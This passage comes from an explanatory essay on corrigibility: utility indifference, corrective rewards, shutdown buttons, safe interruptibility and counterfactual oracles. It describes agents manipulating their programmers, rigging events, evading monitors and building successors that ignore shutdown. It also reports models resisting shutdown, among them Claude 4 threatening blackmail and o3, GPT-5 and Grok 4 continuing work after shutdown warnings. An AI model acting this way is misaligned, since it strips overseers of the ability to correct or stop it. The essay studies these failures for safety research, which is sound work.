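| B′ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With one overall average, the AI is indifferent at first, because both results are worth 1 on average. But if it learns before the measurement that it is in A or A′, then X = 0 is worth 2 and X = 1 is worth 1, so it has a reason to stop the charge from firing. Adjusting within each group prevents this, because both results are then worth 2.

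Shared histories also defeat a trick that a commenter under the post proposed, in which the AI buys a lottery ticket and arranges for the charge to destroy the AI if the ticket loses. Because the AI survives only if it wins, the adjustment might seem to make an explosion as good as winning. Armstrong replied that by the time the measurement happens, the AI has already lost the lottery in both E₁ and E₀. If losing is worth −1, an explosion after losing is also worth −1. The commenter accepted this.

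People probably can't sort all possible worlds into the right groups. An AI would be better at it, but Armstrong warns that delegating the task could be dangerous. He proves that the AI can begin with broad groups and split them when it learns to tell their members apart, without making its earlier calculations wrong. People can also use this result as a rough check on the AI, because the average adjusted utility should be the same for X = 1 as for X = 0 in any combination of groups that they can recognise.

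### True beliefs and lost deterrence

The adjustment does not deceive the AI, which still believes the charge has a 99% chance of firing. Another commenter under *AI indifference through utility manipulation* noted that the AI's makers could get the same behaviour by changing its initial beliefs so that X = 1 had a probability of zero. Armstrong thought this was riskier because a superintelligent AI might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs and change them back. If the AI survived the event, it would also have to make sense of something it had thought impossible.

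The direction of the adjustment matters. If the makers instead lowered the utility of the worlds where the charge fails until it equaled that of the worlds where it fires, defecting at once would be worth 0 whether or not the charge fired. The AI would then behave as if the charge always worked, and would go back to disarming it. Armstrong's version makes the AI behave as if the charge never works.

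Neither version makes the AI friendlier, and Armstrong's can make it more likely to defect. Suppose the AI cannot reach the explosives and cooperating is worth 5. The adjustment raises the value of defecting from 0.1 to 10, so the AI defects when it would otherwise have cooperated. The explosives no longer deter it, and people are safer only if they notice the defection in time to use them.

The commenter who suggested changing the AI's beliefs doubted that the observer would notice anything wrong. An AI that acts as if the explosives were duds still has a reason to avoid alarming the observer, who might be able to stop it in other ways, such as by calling the power plant. It could appear cooperative until it was strong enough to survive anything people might do, and by then the explosives would make little difference.

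Armstrong replied that they might still make some difference. For example, the AI might deal with the other safeguards first, which would give people time to react. But he conceded that explosives were not the best example and suggested other uses, such as making an oracle indifferent to whether anyone reads its answer.

The objection seems right for a patient AI that can hide its plans. Indifference is more useful against an AI that people catch early, because they would have one safeguard that the AI had no reason to attack.

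### Whether anyone could apply it to a real system

Another commenter argued that the method is never useful, because people who know the AI's utility function don't need to adjust it, and people who don't know it can't. Armstrong answered that knowing a utility function is different from knowing whether its results will be good. This is a good reply, since someone can know all the rules of chess and still be unable to predict how a game between two strong players will end.

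A more serious objection is that an AI's utility calculation may not be a separate piece of code that people can modify. Developers train a neural network instead of writing down what it should value, so they have no explicit function u to which they can directly apply the formula.

For an AI that does have an explicit utility function, Armstrong recommends using a quantum measurement for X, or possibly a coin toss in chaotic surroundings, rather than an event that is uncertain only because the AI lacks information. The AI could learn more about such an event, which would change p.

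If the AI became certain that the charge would fire, the calculation could break down. To find U(E₀), the AI divides the total probability-weighted utility of the worlds in E₀ by their total probability. If those worlds have zero probability, it has to divide zero by zero, which could cause a program error. The detonator must therefore have some chance of failing, since the method depends on comparing each explosion with what would have happened without it.

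Armstrong's last caution is that an AI that improves itself may rewrite its utility function. Applying the adjustment a second time changes nothing, because the two averages already match. He expects that an indifferent AI would normally choose an indifferent successor, since it gains nothing by dropping the adjustment. That could change if somebody threatened to destroy every AI that had the adjustment. The AI could also keep the adjustment but undermine its purpose, for example by raising the utility of defecting in worlds where the measurement never happens. Armstrong suggests keeping the adjustment in a separate piece of code that people can easily check.

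### Events that the agent can rig

The explosives are only one use of indifference. Armstrong (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, distinguishes three goals that earlier work had often mixed together:

- **Event-dependent reward:** the agent's reward depends on an event, but the agent has no reason to change the event's probability.
- **Effective disbelief:** the agent acts as if an event will never happen.
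- **Seamless transition:** the agent pursues one goal until a certain time and another afterwards, without trying to cause or prevent the change.

Event-dependent rewards are hard to design because agents can often influence the event. Armstrong's example is a robot that hands out wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink, and later serves the drinks. Half the guests are old enough, and the robot's first impression of a guest's age is right two-thirds of the time. A person checks one guest in a hundred, corrects any wristband mistake and deducts a point from the robot for it. The robot then gains a point if it serves someone with a wristband and loses one if it serves someone without. It can also ask for ID before giving out a wristband, but it loses a point for asking, so asking isn't worthwhile.

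If the robot is honest, it gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough. Half the guests get one, so drinks earn the robot 1/2 a point per guest on average. It loses a point when it makes a mistake and the person checks, which happens with probability 1/3 × 1/100 = 1/300. Its expected reward per guest is 1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300, or about 0.5.

If the robot gives everyone a wristband, it is caught only when a guest is too young and the person checks, which happens with probability 1/2 × 1/100 = 1/200. It then loses a point and serves no drink. Otherwise it gains a point, so its expected reward is 199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100. A robot that maximises reward therefore gives everyone a wristband, including the children.

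The problem is that the reward for drinks depends on who has a wristband, which the robot decides. An event is riggable if the agent's actions can change its probability. It is unriggable if, given the history so far, its probability is the same whichever policy the agent follows from then on.

A guest's age is unriggable, although the robot can learn about it. If a guest looks old enough, the robot puts the probability that they are at 2/3. Asking for ID would raise this to 1 with probability 2/3 and lower it to 0 with probability 1/3, so the expected probability after asking is still 2/3. If the reward for drinks depended on age instead of wristbands, the robot would do best by being honest.

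Armstrong's 2015 paper shows how the same problem can affect an agent that learns its values from people. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it should bake cakes and a 50% chance that it should kill people. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it knows that if it asks, its programmers will choose cake. Asking would lead to one cake, worth 1. If it does not ask, it stays undecided and causes three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it avoids asking. The agent can influence what it will come to value, and it does so in favour of whichever option is easier.

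*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) finds that rigging can be even more wasteful than this. An agent may accept a guaranteed loss on every goal it might have in order to push its learning in a particular direction. The paper also warns that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. This is a difficult trade-off, because people usually want to be able to correct an agent when they find a mistake.

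Armstrong's 2017 paper offers two ways to build an unriggable event from a riggable one. One is to ask what would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. For example, the reward for drinks could depend on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had always asked for ID. The robot can't change the answer by handing out extra wristbands. But this gives people no control over what the agent does now, since the reward depends on what they would have done in a situation that never occurred.

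The other way uses rare random events. Suppose people choose the agent's goal by pressing a button or leaving it unpressed. Very occasionally, a quantum event presses the button automatically or blocks it, and the agent's reward counts only in those cases. If the agent finds the button pressed, it knows the button wasn't blocked, so it can earn a reward only if the press was automatic. It therefore pursues the goal that goes with a pressed button. It gains nothing by influencing the people, because they can't affect the quantum event.

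In practice, people nearly always decide whether to press the button, and the agent follows their decision. However, the agent prepares for the wrong cases. Even if it can see that someone is about to press the button, it may spend half its effort preparing for the tiny chance that something will block the press.

### Acting as if an event were impossible

Effective disbelief needs a simpler change. Let Z be an unriggable event, and let I_Z be 1 if Z happens and 0 otherwise. Armstrong proves that an agent with reward R that treated Z as impossible would behave in the same way as an agent with true beliefs and the reward

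R′ = c I_Z + (1 − I_Z)R,

where c is any constant. If Z happens, the agent gets c whatever it has done. Its expected reward is therefore c × P(Z) + P(not Z) × E(R | not Z). Because Z is unriggable, the agent can't change either probability. It can raise only the last term, its expected reward if Z does not happen, and an agent certain that Z was impossible would maximise the same thing.

Armstrong compares this to betting on a coin. Someone who was sure that the coin would not land heads would bet on tails at any odds. Someone who knew the coin was fair, but whose winnings and losses would not count if it landed heads, would do the same. Nobody could tell from their bets which one had the false belief.

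If Z were riggable, c would no longer be harmless. For example, if c were 5 and the agent expected to earn only 3 without Z, it would try to bring Z about.

In the wristband example, Z could be the event that nobody checks the guest. The robot's reward then counts only for the one guest in a hundred whom a person checks, so it acts as if a check were certain. The person will correct any wrong wristband, so half the checked guests will end up with one whatever the robot does, and the robot will earn an average of 1/2 a point from drinks. An honest robot makes a mistake a third of the time, so it expects 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 of a point per checked guest. A robot that gives everyone a wristband is wrong half the time, so it expects 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. The robot therefore does best by being honest, even though 99 guests in 100 go unchecked.

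### Changing goals without resistance

The chess robot had a reason to resist anyone who tried to make it care about checkers. To remove that reason, Armstrong proposes a corrective reward, which compensates the agent for the change. Suppose an agent is maximising u and its makers want it to maximise v instead. Their signal passes through a random process that almost always lets it through but has a tiny chance of blocking it for good. If the signal gets through, the agent's utility becomes

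v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u).

Here u→v means the change goes through, and u→u means the random process blocks it. The agent loses what it expects to gain from the new goal and receives what it would have expected from the old one.

Suppose the robot expects to win 90 more games of chess if the change is blocked, or 40 games of checkers if it goes through. The corrective reward is 90 − 40 = 50. With the change, the robot expects 40 + 50 = 90, the same as without it, so it has no reason to resist or encourage the change. The 50 is then fixed, so the robot tries to win as many games of checkers as it can. It would still resist changes that its makers had not set it up to accept.

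The robot also does nothing to prepare. If it practised checkers until it expected 60 wins, the corrective reward would fall to 30 and the total would still be 90. It would not give up a single game of chess to practise, and it would throw away the checkers set if that helped it win one more chess game. Armstrong says indifference requires this, though he accepts that it may be undesirable.

*Indifference utility functions* shows that designers can write the old goal, the new goal and the compensation as one fixed utility function. The agent then keeps the same goal throughout, and that goal specifies what to value if the change goes through.

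The same idea can correct the way an agent learns when people interrupt it. Suppose people often stop a robot in a certain corridor. Sarsa, a standard learning algorithm, updates the value of each action using whatever the agent does next, including forced stops, so the robot would learn that the corridor is a bad place to go. In his 2017 paper, Armstrong corrects this by adding back the difference between the value of the action the robot would have taken and the value of the one people forced on it. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, needs no correction because it assumes that the best available action will come next. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* gives the general rule that the compensation is the difference between the value the agent expects before the change and the value it expects after it.

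*Double indifference is better indifference* points out that because the compensation depends on the agent's own expectations, an agent that knows a change is coming can gain by distorting its estimates. If the chess robot modified itself to expect 100 chess wins and only 30 checkers wins, it would receive 70 instead of 50. It has reason to limit the distortion, since it needs the estimates for later decisions. The post proposes a second corrective reward to remove the benefit of changing them.

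The agent will also bet at any odds that its goal will never change, because before the change it plans as if the signal will be blocked. The signal almost always gets through, so the agent would almost always lose. Someone who understood the design could use such bets to take everything the agent had.

The agent also has little reason to keep the arrangement in place. Armstrong notes that it could delete the corrective reward without expecting to lose anything. He suggests letting the agent keep a small fraction of the value it expects from its new goal. This makes the arrangement more stable, but a larger fraction gives the agent more reason to prepare for the change or bring it about.

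A more recent design avoids compensating the agent afterwards. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) considers an agent that must cross a square where it may receive a request to shut down. Pressing a button off the direct route would prevent such requests. The agent goes out of its way to press the button if its makers forbid it to refuse requests, and it tries to trigger requests if they reward it for accepting them.

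Hudson's solution lets the agent refuse a shutdown request without penalty, and rewards each action according to what the agent predicts it would have earned by refusing. The agent also gets a small bonus for accepting. Suppose the direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses any request, the detour is worth 9, and the bonus is 0.1. The agent then gets 10.1 for taking the direct route and accepting, 10 for taking it and refusing, and 9.1 for taking the detour and accepting. It therefore takes the direct route and shuts down if asked.

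As with the explosives, this works only if interfering with the safeguard leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. The agent must also consider only its immediate reward, so that it gains nothing later by keeping its present goal.

Hudson tested the design in simple grid worlds, where it produced the intended behaviour. In an experiment with language models, they disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down much less often when the design was added to the prompt. This is encouraging, but a prompt only instructs a model to act on such a goal, so the experiment does not show that training would give a model that goal.

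## The shutdown button and the limits of indifference

A working shutdown button requires more than indifference, because the system also has to stop when someone presses it. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong (2015) worked out what else such a button requires in *Corrigibility*. They didn't expect anyone to fit a real AI with exactly this kind of button. They studied shutdown because it is a crude form of correction that they could describe in a small mathematical model.

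### Three steps and five requirements

The model has three steps:

1. The agent takes a first action, a₁.
2. The programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent sees which.
3. The agent takes a second action, a₂. Shutting down is one of its options.

The programmers have two utility functions. U_N describes the agent's normal work and may contain mistakes, which is why they want a button. U_S rewards shutting down safely. They have to combine these into one function, U, that meets five requirements:

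1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose U_S assigns a fixed utility, c, to shutting down and less to carrying on. The agent then shuts down when somebody presses the button, so it meets the first requirement. But c also affects whether the agent prefers that somebody press it.

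In an invented example, an agent in a factory expects to make 100 parts if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will. For the price of 2 parts, it could reassure the programmers, which would cut that chance to 10%, or alarm them, which would raise it to 90%. Its expected utility depends on c as follows:

| Shutdown payoff, c | Do neither | Reassure the programmers | Alarm the programmers |
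|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 88.2 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 98.2 | 99.8 |
| 200 | 150 | 108.2 | 189.8 |

The agent protects itself when the payoff is 0 and tries to get itself shut down when the payoff is 200. Soares and colleagues prove that whenever an agent can sacrifice some utility to make a press less likely, a low enough payoff makes that worthwhile, and whenever it can do so to make a press more likely, a high enough payoff does. Setting the payoff too high may be the more dangerous mistake, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately do harm so that its programmers would press it.

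In the factory, the agent leaves the programmers alone if c is between 95.5 and 100.5. If the agent lost only a tenth of a part by manipulating them, that range would shrink from 5 points to a quarter of a point. The programmers would therefore need to know almost exactly how much the agent could achieve if the button were not pressed. They are unlikely to know this when they build the agent, and the figure changes as the agent works. For example, an agent that wins a lottery has more to lose from shutdown.

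### The correction term

Soares and colleagues adapt Armstrong's idea so that the payoff adjusts itself. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets U_N. If somebody does, it gets U_S + f(a₁), where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. In the factory, avoiding both kinds of manipulation is now worth 100 whether or not anyone presses the button. Either kind is worth 98, whatever c is, so the agent leaves the programmers alone.

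The correction depends only on the first action, so it does not affect the choice at the third step. An agent that sees a press maximises U_S, which meets the first requirement. Soares and colleagues also prove that the agent won't give up any U_N just to change the chance of a press. Before the programmers decide, it behaves exactly like an agent that maximises U_N and is certain nobody will press the button. This meets the fifth requirement, at least on a literal reading, and appears to meet the second and third.

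### Successors that ignore the button

The agent fails the fourth requirement completely. Suppose it has to write the software for the cranes before starting a construction project. Including code that makes the cranes stop safely after the button is pressed would reduce the utility it expects from the project, which is 100, by 0.01. After a press, U_S would be −1,000,000 if the cranes kept moving and 0 if they stopped.

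Without the stopping code, the correction f is 100 − (−1,000,000) = 1,000,100, so after a press the agent gets −1,000,000 + 1,000,100 = 100. With the code, it gets 99.99, so it leaves the code out. Making U_S harsher wouldn't help, because f would grow by the same amount.

An agent that plans as if nobody will ever press the button has no reason to prepare for a press. Soares and colleagues think this is the harder of the two failures to repair, because compensating the agent for whatever it loses at shutdown is central to the method. The fourth and fifth requirements also conflict. Keeping every successor obedient takes time and effort, and nobody has specified how much an agent should spend on it. There should be a limit, because otherwise the agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

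Someone also has to write U_S, and it isn't obvious what a builder should do on shutdown. Stopping every machine at once could injure people nearby, while dismantling a half-finished building could keep parts of the agent running for days.

### Managing the news

The other failure concerns the second and third requirements. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the coin, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, or it can build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

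With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value of U_N given no press is 10. The correction term raises the expected value after a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore values building the arm at 10 and builds it, although building it doesn't make the coin any less likely to land tails. Soares and colleagues compare this to "managing the news", a phrase the philosopher David Lewis used for acting to get good evidence instead of good results.

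The same reasoning applies however unlikely the good outcome is. An agent could take a wild gamble and arrange for the button to be pressed in every case but the best one. If it had no access to the button, it might commit to doing damage whenever its luck was bad, so that people would shut it down. And if people tended to shut it down after what it considered very good news, it would have a reason to change those people.

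Armstrong's 2010 version of utility indifference prevents a similar trick with a lottery ticket because it compares only worlds with the same history. The correction f(a₁) instead uses a single average over everything that might follow the first action.

Making the agent treat the probability of a button press as fixed does not solve the problem. Arbital's entry on Armstrong's method describes an AI that treats this probability as fixed at 25%, while an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. The AI arranges to press the button only if the asteroid hits, and then plans as if the chance of a collision had fallen to 25%.

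A better repair, known as causal indifference, has the agent consider what would happen if something outside its control set the button one way or the other, instead of what is likely given that nobody pressed it. Setting the button from outside has no effect on the coin, so the arm is worth only 5. The agent also gives weight to the case in which the button is pressed, so it has a reason to write the code that stops the cranes. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, conclude that causally indifferent agents avoid building successors that ignore shutdown, but have no incentive to keep people properly informed. According to Arbital's entry, an agent that ignores real links between the button and other events may also treat the world it is actually in as almost impossible.

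### Interruptions during learning

An agent that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid interruptions without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. Trips outside therefore earn only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers care more about the boxes outside.

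Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, not as part of the task. They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it tends towards the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They prove that Q-learning and a corrected version of Sarsa have this property, and that even an idealised agent able to learn any deterministic, computable environment can have it.

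The agent still has to explore, so their design ignores some presses, though fewer as time goes on. On the schedule they use for the idealised agent, a press at step t works with probability 1 − 1/log(t + 1). At the millionth step, a press would still have about a 7% chance of failing, in which case the operator would have to press again.

Safe interruptibility imposes the first requirement by force and meets the second and third for agents that can't rewrite themselves. It doesn't address successors, and it leaves the agent unprepared for predictable interruptions, such as one at two o'clock every morning. Orseau and Armstrong thought these might need a completely different solution. They were also unsure whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, could be made safely interruptible. This uncertainty matters more now because developers often use such methods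 to train language models with rewards.

### Agents that are unsure what people want

If an agent is trying to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is, an instruction to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this idea in their 2017 off-switch game to show that such an agent can have a positive reason to keep its off switch. But *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, as they had, that if the agent can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and only then decide.

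Soares and colleagues had already warned that an agent can be uncertain about how to achieve its goal without doubting the goal itself. If its programmers tell it to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, it may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, but still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much damage one programming error can do. A person wants one of two things, with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which. A risky action is worth 2 to the person in one case and −50 in the other, while a safe action is always worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the agent value the risky action at 54 instead of −50 in the second case. An agent with this error always takes the risky action, whatever the person tells it. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of the possible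 outcomes, an average loss of 2.5, and never gains more than 2 in the rest, so they lose on average.

Carey then adds a shutdown button and tries several ways of making it work:

- If the agent decides for itself whether to obey, the faulty agent ignores the button, which violates the first requirement.
- If programmers hard-code obedience, the person can expect to gain 0.9. But if the agent can take a route that avoids the button, the faulty one does so, which violates the second requirement.
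- If shutting down earns a large reward, even an agent without the error seeks shutdown and gets nothing done, which violates the third.
- If shutting down earns whatever the agent would have expected from carrying on, the result depends on tiny costs. The agent accepts the button if avoiding it costs slightly more, but avoids it if it can gain slightly by reusing the button's parts. The same goes for building a successor without a button, so this can violate the fourth requirement.

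The error rate is arbitrary and the games are very simple. But people need a shutdown button most when something else has gone wrong, and the reassuring results about uncertain agents assume that the agent interprets instructions correctly.

### What the person at the button has to do

An obedient agent is little use if nobody knows when to stop it. Carey and Everitt therefore define a form of corrigibility that involves both the agent and the person. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. It has to meet three conditions:

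- **Obedience:** the chatbot and any agents it has created shut down whenever the person asks.
- **Vigilance:** the chatbot behaves so that the person asks for shutdown whenever, on the information they have, carrying on looks worse than stopping.
- **Caution:** shutting the chatbot down would not leave the person worse off on average.

Without the third condition, the chatbot could make itself indispensable, so even a vigilant person would never dare to stop it. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions does the person no harm on average. But the conditions still allow some manipulation. For example, an agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant person would let it continue because the overall result was good.

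Utility indifference can ensure only a weak version of obedience, and only if the agent's earlier actions have left it able to shut down. As Hudson describes it, Koen Holtman's 2020 proposal adds a term to the agent's utility function that cancels the expected effect of a change of goal. Carey and Everitt group it with the indifference methods, which may give an agent no reason to maintain equipment it uses only during shutdown.

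Carey and Everitt also offer an algorithm that guarantees all three conditions by making them constraints on what the agent may do. But checking vigilance and caution exactly requires the person's true utility function, and anyone who had that could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for a button. They suggest approximations, such as favouring actions with small or reversible effects.

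### Preferences with gaps

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems about which features of an agent lead to trouble with a shutdown button. In the first, he showed that, under conditions that look fairly innocent, an agent that cares whether the button is pressed will try to cause or prevent a press, depending on which it prefers.

The second suggests that useful agents will usually have one of these preferences. Suppose an agent could discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers discovering more in a life of a given length. This gives 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of these pairs.

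The third theorem concerns patience. An agent patient enough to prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today may give up the 50 to avoid being shut down before tomorrow's work. Making it less patient would reduce this danger but also make it less useful.

Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. The smallest improvement to either option breaks exact indifference, which is why f(a₁) has to keep adjusting. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes training agents with incomplete preferences instead. The agent would have no preference between lives of different lengths, even if one of them improved a little. Someone who can't choose between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician may be in a similar position, since a slightly higher salary for doctors would not decide it for them. The agent would still prefer more facts to fewer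 in lives of the same length. To train it, developers would give it less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length.

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that agents with incomplete preferences would make choices that leave them worse off, much like Omohundro's traveller, who wastes fuel by driving in circles. For example, an agent might prefer A+ to A but have no preference between either of them and B. It might then swap A+ for B and B for A, ending up with something worse than it started with. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents theorems to show that such agents need not choose this way. In this example, the agent could remember that it had given up A+ and refuse A.

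The loss of usefulness is harder to avoid. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) discusses an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button made the game longer. The agents were close to neutral about the game's length and collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length. But if a short game offered 1 coin and a long one 100, a fully neutral agent would choose the short game half the time and average 50.5 coins. Thorstad objects that a longer life is often worth preferring because the agent can do more good with it.

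Thornley's proposal therefore gives up part of the fifth requirement. It stops an agent from sacrificing anything to avoid or seek shutdown, but an agent that chose lengths at random might still avoid shutdown if doing so required no sacrifice. Thornley's statement of the problem also has no separate requirement about successors.

Thorstad also questions whether the theorems show that a dangerous agent would resist a request to stop. A dog may want to eat something off the pavement and still drop it when its owner asks. An agent might likewise prefer to keep working but stop when asked, either because the request warns it of a danger or because it cares about respecting people's wishes. Thornley's first theorem assumes that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. Thorstad is right that this assumption needs a defence. But the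 alternative, that a request could lead the agent to stop, needs one too, since Carey's faulty agent receives the request and draws the wrong conclusion from it.

### Objectives in a strict order

Designers could also avoid a delicate balance by ranking objectives so that no amount of a lower one makes up for losing a higher one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for using such rankings together with incomplete preferences. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, first posted in 2025 and published in 2026, constructs an agent with five objectives in this order:

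1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The reward for the task has an upper limit, and the weights on the other objectives are large enough to outweigh it. For example, if the task could change the score by at most 20 points and acting without approval lost 200, acting without approval would never be worthwhile.

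Nayebi proves that this agent meets the first, second, third and fifth requirements in a one-round game. With more rounds, it also meets the fourth, because every agent it creates inherits the same five objectives. This is the most complete construction so far, but the agent has to ask before every action. Carey had rejected a similar idea because constant deference removes much of the reason for giving an AI autonomy.

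The theorem for many rounds is also much narrower than it appears. It allows for errors in the agent's learning and planning, but its conditions can hold only if the agent values reward one round ahead at less than a ninth of reward now, and its upper bound on the chance of failure grows more than ninefold with each extra round. A useful agent that plans weeks ahead would be far outside its scope, which is the conflict between patience and safety that Thornley described. Nayebi also shows that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good, so the result still depends on a vigilant person.

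### Shutdown in trained language models

Developers can't apply f(a₁) or Armstrong's original formula directly to a trained language model, because the model has no explicit utility function to edit. Nayebi says the ranked objectives are not a ready-made solution for current language models either, since developers would first have to find ways to train each one.

Developers instead try to train models to accept shutdown. According to *The Veto Variable*, the best reply to its own pessimism is Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could produce a stable habit of accepting correction. The habit would have to carry over to situations unlike those in training. Thornley doubts anyone could be confident that it would, because a model might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference its trainers had penalised.

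Companies also write rules for their models in ordinary language. These rules can require a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around a restriction. They can also rank human control above finishing a task, much as Nayebi's objectives do, but no proof supports the rules.

Tests on models from 2025 gave mixed results. In one test that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down, and it threatened to reveal the supervisor's affair. In a larger study, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that they were about to be shut down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, kept working in 88% to 95% of trials.

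Clear instructions greatly reduced resistance. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when they said that this instruction took priority over every other. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely if the instructions explained how to comply. The models also complied when told why they were being shut down, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them.

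Thorstad concludes that this is weak evidence that models would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The maths study used one task, in which continuing harmed nobody, and most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions came from one model. The models may have given the maths problems priority over an ambiguous warning, which is a simpler explanation than self-preservation. That would be less alarming, but it would still violate the first requirement, and someone stopping a system in an emergency may not have time to word the request carefully.

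## The weaknesses that boxing, oracles and indifference share

The counterfactual oracle is an application of utility indifference. It follows from the reward that Armstrong uses to make an agent act as if an event Z were impossible:

R′ = c I_Z + (1 − I_Z)R.

Let Z be the event that somebody reads the oracle's answer, let the constant c be 0, and let R be the forecasting score S(F, o). Nobody reads the answer only when there is an erasure, so 1 − I_Z equals I_E and the formula becomes

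R′ = I_E S(F, o).

This is the reward that Armstrong and O'Rourke give the counterfactual oracle. The oracle knows that people will probably read its answer, but it chooses the same answer as an oracle that was certain nobody would read it. In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had already suggested making an oracle indifferent to whether people read its answers.

The formula works only if Z is unriggable, which is why a random draw decides whether there is an erasure. Suppose the operators instead read only the answers that looked interesting. If scores ran from 0 to 1, the oracle would expect a higher score from an unread answer than from a read one, so it would have a reason to write something dull. If the score were −(F − o)², which is never above zero, the highest score the oracle could get would be the zero it receives when people read its answer, so it would have a reason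 to attract readers, even with a false alarm.

The design also needs a box, because after an erasure the answer has to stay in a store that nobody can read and that affects nothing else. A flaw in the box would therefore undermine the indifference too.

### What each method needs and what it leaves behind

| Method | What it restricts | What its designers need | What remains if it fails | What it costs |
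|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | What the system can reach, learn and send | Knowledge of every channel in and out | A system with its original goals, held only by any barriers that are left | Convenience, speed and many useful abilities |
| Counterfactual oracle | What the system gains by influencing its readers | A random draw and a judge that the system can't influence | A system with a reason to mislead its readers | Erased answers, and forecasts that ignore their own effects |
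| Low-bandwidth oracle | The answers the system can choose | A list on which every answer, and every combination of answers, is safe | A harmful choice from a short list | Any idea that isn't on the list |
| Utility indifference | The system's reason to influence one event | Access to its utility function, and a correct definition of the event | An agent at large with a reason to cause or prevent the event | Preparation for the event, and protection against foolish bets |

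Boxing requires the least knowledge of the system, since people can confine a machine whose goals they know nothing about. Indifference requires access to the system's goals but not an understanding of them, and Armstrong intends it for rewards too complicated for people to follow. A box becomes less reliable as the system inside becomes more capable, but Armstrong expects indifference to last even if the agent becomes much more capable than the people controlling it, because greater ability does not give an agent a reason to do something that gains it nothing.

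A failure of indifference is worse than a failure of boxing, though, because an indifferent agent is already acting in the world. If the adjustment is wrong, there may be nothing else to stop the agent. If one part of a box fails, the system may still lack a network connection, equipment and knowledge of its operators.

### Boundaries and events that people define wrongly

Each method depends on a definition. The designers of a box have to decide what counts as a channel to the outside, and Lampson doubted that anyone could list every channel even for ordinary software. The designers of a counterfactual oracle have to decide what counts as reading an answer. If a backup of an erased answer ends up in the training data of another AI, no person has read it, but it can still affect the world.

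Indifference has a subtler version of this problem. In Armstrong's mathematics, an event is defined by the probability that it happened in each complete history of the agent's observations and actions. Two events that always occur together in the agent's model therefore have the same probabilities, and the formula does not distinguish between them. For example, a model might treat "somebody pressed the button" and "the agent received the shutdown signal" as one event. If the wire later broke, somebody could press the button without the agent receiving the signal, and nobody would have specified which event the agent should be indifferent to.

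The designers also have to calculate with the agent's own model of the world, even where that model is mistaken. The chess robot described earlier expects 90 more wins at chess, or 40 at checkers if its makers change its goal, so a corrective reward of 50 makes it indifferent. If its makers think it will win only 80 games of chess, they will set the reward at 40. The robot then values the change at 80, which is less than 90, so it resists. If they overestimate its chess wins, it will try to bring the change about.

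Adding more rules to a definition may not help. Soares and colleagues consider an agent whose utility function penalises deceiving its programmers. If the agent would still gain by changing their beliefs, the penalty gives it a reason to look for ways to do so that the definition of deception doesn't cover.

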